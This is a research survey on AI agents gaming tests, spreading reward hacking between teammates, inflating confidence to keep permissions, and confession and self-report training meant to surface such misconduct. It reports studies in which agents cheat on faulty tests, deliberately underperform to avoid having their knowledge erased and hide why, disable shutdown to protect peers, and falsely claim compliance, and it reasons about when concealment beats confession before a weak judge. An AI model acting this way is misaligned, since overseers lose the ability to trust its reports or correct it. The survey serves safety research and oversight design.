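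The sales agent's instructions made the quota its top priority and told it only to "avoid" large discounts and a product about to be discontinued. A model could reasonably have treated these instructions as preferences, though that hardly excuses taking credit for a colleague's sale. When the prompt explicitly forbade the invalid sales, the rate fell to nearly zero. Such bans helped less in the coding settings, and operators can forbid only the tricks they have thought of.

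Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which mostly rewards answers that a program can check. The training raised the average rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a model from gaming 10% of its runs to gaming 27%. This supports METR's explanation that models learn the behavior in training.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

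The studies above tested agents one at a time, but many agents now read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents to report such problems and forbade them to tailor their code to the tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

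When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of all submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced the spread of cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. Demoting the first agent to cheat would therefore not fully prevent the spread if its teammates could still read its work. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the rejected cheat would.

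Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem in those networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

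Cheating also became more common when agents learned how the system judged their work. Of 68 single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. In a comparison group of 68 that had an empty team record and wasn't told this, 4 cheated. Telling an agent exactly which numbers determine its permissions might have a similar effect, though Vaid didn't study permissions.

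Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The automatic check would have rejected all 84 honest reports, because it accepted only code that passed every visible test. A permission rule based on acceptance would therefore have demoted Claude Opus 5.5 and promoted the agents that cheated. Locking the scoring code can't fix this, because the scoring code worked as written and the error was in the test.

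The 94% figure doesn't apply to ordinary work. Every task contained a test that an honest agent had to fail, the researchers planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model. The comparisons between groups are more informative, because a single change to the record often altered the same model's behavior.

### The incentive to keep permissions

Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a database and will lose write access if its recorded accuracy drops below 90%. It can't finish without that access, so it has a reason to keep the number high, either by working more carefully or by altering the record. It has this reason as long as it is pursuing the task and knows about the rule, even if it doesn't want power or value its own survival.

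Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse a simpler case, in which an agent needs approval for a single action and approval depends on the confidence it reports. Let p be the true chance of success, r the reported confidence and T the threshold for approval. Leaving out a constant, the agent's expected payoff is

V = −w_C · (r − p)² + w_A · q(r) · R,

where q(r) is 1 if r is at least T and 0 otherwise, R is the reward for acting, and the weights w_C and w_A determine how much accuracy and autonomy count. When p is below T, an honest report has a payoff of zero. Raising the report to T costs w_C · (T − p)² and gains w_A · R, so exaggeration pays whenever

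w_A · R > w_C · (T − p)².

With a threshold of 0.8, a true chance of 0.6 and a reward of 1, an agent gains by exaggerating once the weight on autonomy exceeds 4% of the weight on accuracy. The exaggeration is also hard to detect. The number of outcomes that must be checked grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so halving the exaggeration requires about four times as many checks.

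An experiment with 540 configurations agreed with the theory, and Lovén and colleagues repeated it on two more families of open models. The procedure drew several answers from a model and kept the one that scored best, so the results are evidence that selecting for approval favours exaggerated confidence, but not that a model will exaggerate on its own initiative to keep its access. One remedy they propose is to get the confidence figure from a separate critic that gains nothing from the agent's autonomy. The critic has to judge the chance of success well, or it will approve actions it should block.

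Selection of this kind may already happen outside the laboratory. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually give a failed run the same score whether or not the agent admits the failure, so a false claim of success doesn't lower the score. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that common deployment metrics, such as task completion rate, make an agent look worse when it asks more questions, even justified ones. An operator that chose models by these numbers could end up with agents that overclaim, even if no agent planned to.

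The case that agents falsify their metrics deliberately is weaker. An agent may not know that its metrics affect its permissions. If it has no memory between sessions, a later demotion doesn't interfere with its current task. False reports are common. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. But that figure doesn't separate honest errors from deliberate false reports, including any meant to keep access.

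No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents falsify their accuracy, override rate or latency to keep standing permissions. The agents in METR's and Vaid's tests stood to gain a high score or an "accepted" label, not access. The closest evidence concerns replacement and shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested acted to preserve itself or another model, in some cases by deliberately putting errors in its answers or disabling the shutdown process. Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the ways models protected others from shutdown. Losing one tool is a much milder threat, and models may react to it differently.

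A direct test of the incentive argument could copy the design of the email experiment. Researchers would give an agent an editable log of its own performance. In half of the runs, they would tell the agent that it will lose write access if the log shows poor performance, and in the other half that the log will only be archived. More false entries in the runs where it could lose access would support the argument. Even without that result, an operator has good reason to lock the log, because o3 tried to falsify scores that brought it no benefit.

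## OpenAI's training of models to confess

METR thinks models like o3 learn to falsify scores because training rewards high scores. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write a report in which lying earns no such reward. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, answers a request and then writes a "confession" about whether the answer complied with its instructions. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents do not affect the reward for the answer.

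### One training step

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words.

1. The model writes the letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the sentence has that many words.
2. Another language model judges the letter. If it counts badly, it may accept the labels and give the letter a high reward.
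3. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities. It reports that it described the sport as asked but got the word counts wrong.
4. A separate reward model scores only the confession. Admitting the wrong counts raises this score.
5. Training makes such confessions more likely, and the letter keeps any reward it earned.

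ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that a quarter of the training examples rewarded the confession and the rest rewarded the answer, so the model doesn't have to receive both rewards for the same example.

A simple model shows why OpenAI keeps the rewards apart. Suppose the judge accepts a true confession with probability a and a false denial with probability l. An accepted report earns C, and admitting a violation costs D elsewhere. The model then earns more by confessing if

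(a − l) · C > D.

OpenAI's training sets D to zero, so an honest confession earns more reward than a denial whenever a is larger than l. With a at 0.9, l at 0.5 and C at 1, the difference is 0.4. If confessing also reduced the model's reward for the answer by more than 0.4, denying the violation would earn more.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that *a* will usually be larger than *l* because the truth is easier to support than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then has a higher expected reward on the main task. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge has to check only that claim instead of searching the whole program for faults.

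OpenAI tested this argument by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. As the model learned tricks like the false labels, the judge got worse at detecting wrong word counts in the letters. Meanwhile, the confessions got more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that confessions can stay honest while answers get worse, at least for failures that are easy to verify once somebody points them out.

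Models may still have an incentive to hide subtle cheating. One reader of Barak and colleagues' post imagined a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing a hidden trick and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it. In the formula, l is then 99.9% and a is 95%, so the model does better by concealing the trick, even though confessing carries no penalty. The OpenAI researchers replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the model, and heavy penalties for leaving tampering out of a confession.

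### The two meanings of the miss rate

OpenAI evaluated the model on tests designed to make it misbehave, such as by hallucinating, breaking instructions or cheating on impossible tasks. In one test that VentureBeat describes, the model would have its knowledge erased if it scored above 50%. It deliberately answered half of the questions wrong and hid this in its answer, but admitted it in its confession.

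OpenAI's main result is a "false negative" rate of 4.4%. This is the chance that the model both breaks an instruction and fails to confess, averaged over the tests. It isn't the share of violations that the model leaves unconfessed. The two are related by

P(violation and no confession) = P(violation) · P(no confession, given a violation).

The hallucination tests show the difference. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of Joglekar and colleagues' paper, gives these shares of all runs across five tests:

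| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The false negative rate of 2.9% is a share of all runs. The model hallucinated in 42.1% of runs, so it did not confess about 7% of its hallucinations. The reported shares add up to only 95.3% of runs. If all the missing runs were unconfessed hallucinations, the 7% would rise to 16%.

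Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* reports that the model confessed with an average probability of 74.3% across all 12 tests, and that it confessed at least half the time in 11 of them. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* specifies that the 11-of-12 result covers only runs in which the model misbehaved, so the average almost certainly does too. On average, then, the model did not confess to about 26% of its violations, nearly six times the 4.4% figure.

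Very different agents can also have the same false negative rate. An agent that breaks a rule in 80% of runs and conceals 5% of those violations has a rate of 4%, and so does an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs and conceals 80% of those violations. An operator who wants to know whether confessions will catch violations needs the share of violations left unconfessed, which is 5% for the first agent and 80% for the second.

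That share can be highest for the agents an operator most needs to restrict. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents running on 12 models wrote after breaking rules at work. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in only 1 to 9 of the 19 or 20 cases examined per model. The other six disclosed theirs in most cases. In 12 of its 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied.

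False confessions also matter if they count against an agent. In the hallucination tests, the model confessed in about 21% of the runs in which it hadn't hallucinated. At that rate, a monitor that demotes an agent for 10 confessions in 50 actions would do so in more than half of 50-action windows, even if the agent never hallucinated. The rate is probably lower in routine work, because these tests deliberately asked about facts the model was unlikely to know.

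### Whether training made the model more honest

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that it did. He says self-report training could work either by correcting a model that would otherwise lie or by creating a separate channel in which the model is honest even if it lies elsewhere.

His group has evidence for the first. Training on honest self-reports raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training data. Three of these settings used models that the researchers had trained to lie. The group also tried to create a separate honest channel, but this worked no better than making the model more honest in general, and the channel repeated the lies in the model's ordinary answers.

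Marks points out that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and that nothing in OpenAI's tests clearly pushed it to lie in a confession. Joglekar and colleagues found no deliberate omissions in the missed confessions of either the trained or the untrained model. If the model wasn't lying before the training, there were no lies to remove, and Marks's best guess is that the training made its confessions more thorough.

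The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that they chose the tests to induce bad behavior rather than dishonest confessions. They say greater thoroughness may explain the gain, but they don't rule out that honesty improved too. They think it unlikely that the model just learned to satisfy one grader, because the judge in the tests checked for one specific misbehavior, while the judge in training scored general accuracy. They also argue that trying harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

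The weak-judge experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because it had no comparison run without confession training. The OpenAI researchers expect confessions in such a run would have stayed about as accurate as at the start. Marks suspects they might have improved, since a model that learns a trick may get better at recognising it. He would find a test more convincing if a model without confession training lied in its confessions.

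The gain is useful to an operator whichever side is right. Barak and colleagues later tested a somewhat improved version of the training by comparing the model's confessions before and after it. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions after training more often listed the misbehavior as a failure to meet an objective and less often expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened.

The exception was the test of deliberate underperformance, where confessions seemed to get worse. The trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the score at which OpenAI would decline to deploy it. An operator reading such a confession would think the agent was bad at maths and miss that it had lowered its score on purpose.

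### What confessions leave out

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. An agent that rates its failed patches as probably correct, as Kaddour and colleagues' agents did, will presumably leave those failures out of its confessions.

The tests also covered only kinds of misbehavior the researchers already knew to look for. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a confession, because its structure is fixed, may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. They suggest that a model's written reasoning, which has no fixed structure, is more likely to reveal them. In many of their early comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning. However, those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer,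 which a confession isn't designed to report.

Confessions come after the answer, so they report a problem without preventing it. VentureBeat suggests that a system could reject an answer or send it to a human if the model confesses to a violation. This works for a draft, but not after an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

### Reports during the action

An agent could also report a violation while committing it. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a tool named "report_scheming" whenever they covertly worked toward a hidden goal. The researchers instructed agents to pursue hidden side tasks in 45 artificial environments, inserted the tool call next to each harmful step, and trained the models on about 400 pairs of examples. They aimed to create a habit of reporting, not to change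 the model's goals or make it honest in general.

They then measured the share of runs in 15 new environments in which an attack succeeded and nothing detected it:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

Like OpenAI's 4.4%, these figures combine how often a model misbehaves with how often it fails to report doing so. If training left the number of successful attacks unchanged, GPT-4.1 failed to report about 11% of them, Gemini 22% and GPT-4.1 mini 42%. False alarms on harmless runs were close to zero, so these reports are much better suited to triggering a demotion than the confessions in the hallucination tests.

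The reporting habit also carried over to misbehavior that nobody had requested. In one scenario, an agent sent confidential information to a competitor and also called the reporting tool. But agents reported less often when the instructions described the hidden task as routine compliance work. Reports and an outside monitor caught different attacks, and Lee and colleagues got the best protection by combining them.

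### If a confession costs the agent its permissions

OpenAI's training removed the penalty for confessing, but automatically restricting an agent's permissions after it confesses could bring that penalty back. This is an inference from how the training works, and no published study appears to have tested it.

Demoting an agent doesn't change its model. Unless the agent learns about the rule from its instructions or memory, it is as likely to confess after the demotion as before. The penalty returns if the operator uses the results for later training. Suppose one agent confesses that it skipped a safety check, loses write access and can't finish its task, while another skips the same check, conceals this and finishes. If the operator trains the next version to complete more tasks, the training rewards the concealed violation but not the confessed one. D in the formula is then above zero again,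 although nobody meant to penalize honesty. Selecting the version of an agent that loses its permissions less often could have the same effect.

The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less useful if developers use them to train away bad behavior. Such training favors models that behave well, but also models that misbehave and hide it.

The closest experimental evidence on the size of a penalty comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained small models to judge whether a program was correct. A model earned a reward b for answering "correct", even when the program had a bug. It earned r for answering "buggy" only if it also gave an input on which the program failed. If a share p of those inputs are valid, the honest answer about a buggy program pays more on average when

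p · r / b > 1.

One coding model started with a p of 0.735. When both rewards were set to 1, an honest "buggy" earned 0.735 on average and a bluff earned 1, so the reward for honesty, r, had to be above 1.36 for honesty to earn more than bluffing. Across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school maths, training never ended with honesty collapsed when the ratio of average honest reward to bluffing reward was above 1. At a ratio of 0.92 on the harder logic puzzles, honest answers fell to between 4% and 15% in three training runs, then recovered to at most 47%.

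A small penalty can therefore have a large effect once it makes lying earn more reward than honesty. A model that stops answering honestly may still know the right answer. On the easier puzzles, a simple classifier could still find the answer in such a model's internal state.

An operator who offers a large reward for confessing, to offset the penalty of demotion, might get many false confessions. At a ratio of 3, two coding models called about half of correct programs buggy. These models were judging programs, not their own conduct, so the thresholds themselves don't transfer to confessions.

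Training can also penalize honest reports by accident. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times and rewarded it only for solving them. Depending on the run, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures.

The training method compares several answers to the same puzzle and makes those with below-average rewards less likely. An admission of failure is part of a failed answer, so training discourages the admission along with the mistake. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, protecting admissions from this effect raised the share of admitted failures by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger tests showed that the effect didn't explain most of the variation between runs. Still, the pilot is direct evidence that rewarding a model for the task can affect its honesty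 about the result. OpenAI's separate rewards are meant to prevent this.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues also found that rewarding admissions could restore them only if the model still made some. If demotions train an agent to stop confessing, its operator might therefore be unable to restore confessions by rewarding them.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change how the model does its tasks. Later training on tasks could still affect the reporter by changing the model underneath it. An operator would also have to keep the effects of demotion out of the reporter's own training.

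A more direct remedy is to make concealment cost more than confession. Suppose a confessed violation costs the agent D, a concealed one costs K if a check finds it, and the operator thoroughly checks a random share s of runs. Confessing then costs less on average when

D < s · K.

If the operator checks 5% of runs, K has to be more than 20 times D. A permission system can't raise K indefinitely, since it can do no more than remove all of the agent's permissions. The consequence of a confession would therefore have to be mild, such as a day of human review for one type of task, and the operator would still have to block any action the confession showed to be dangerous.
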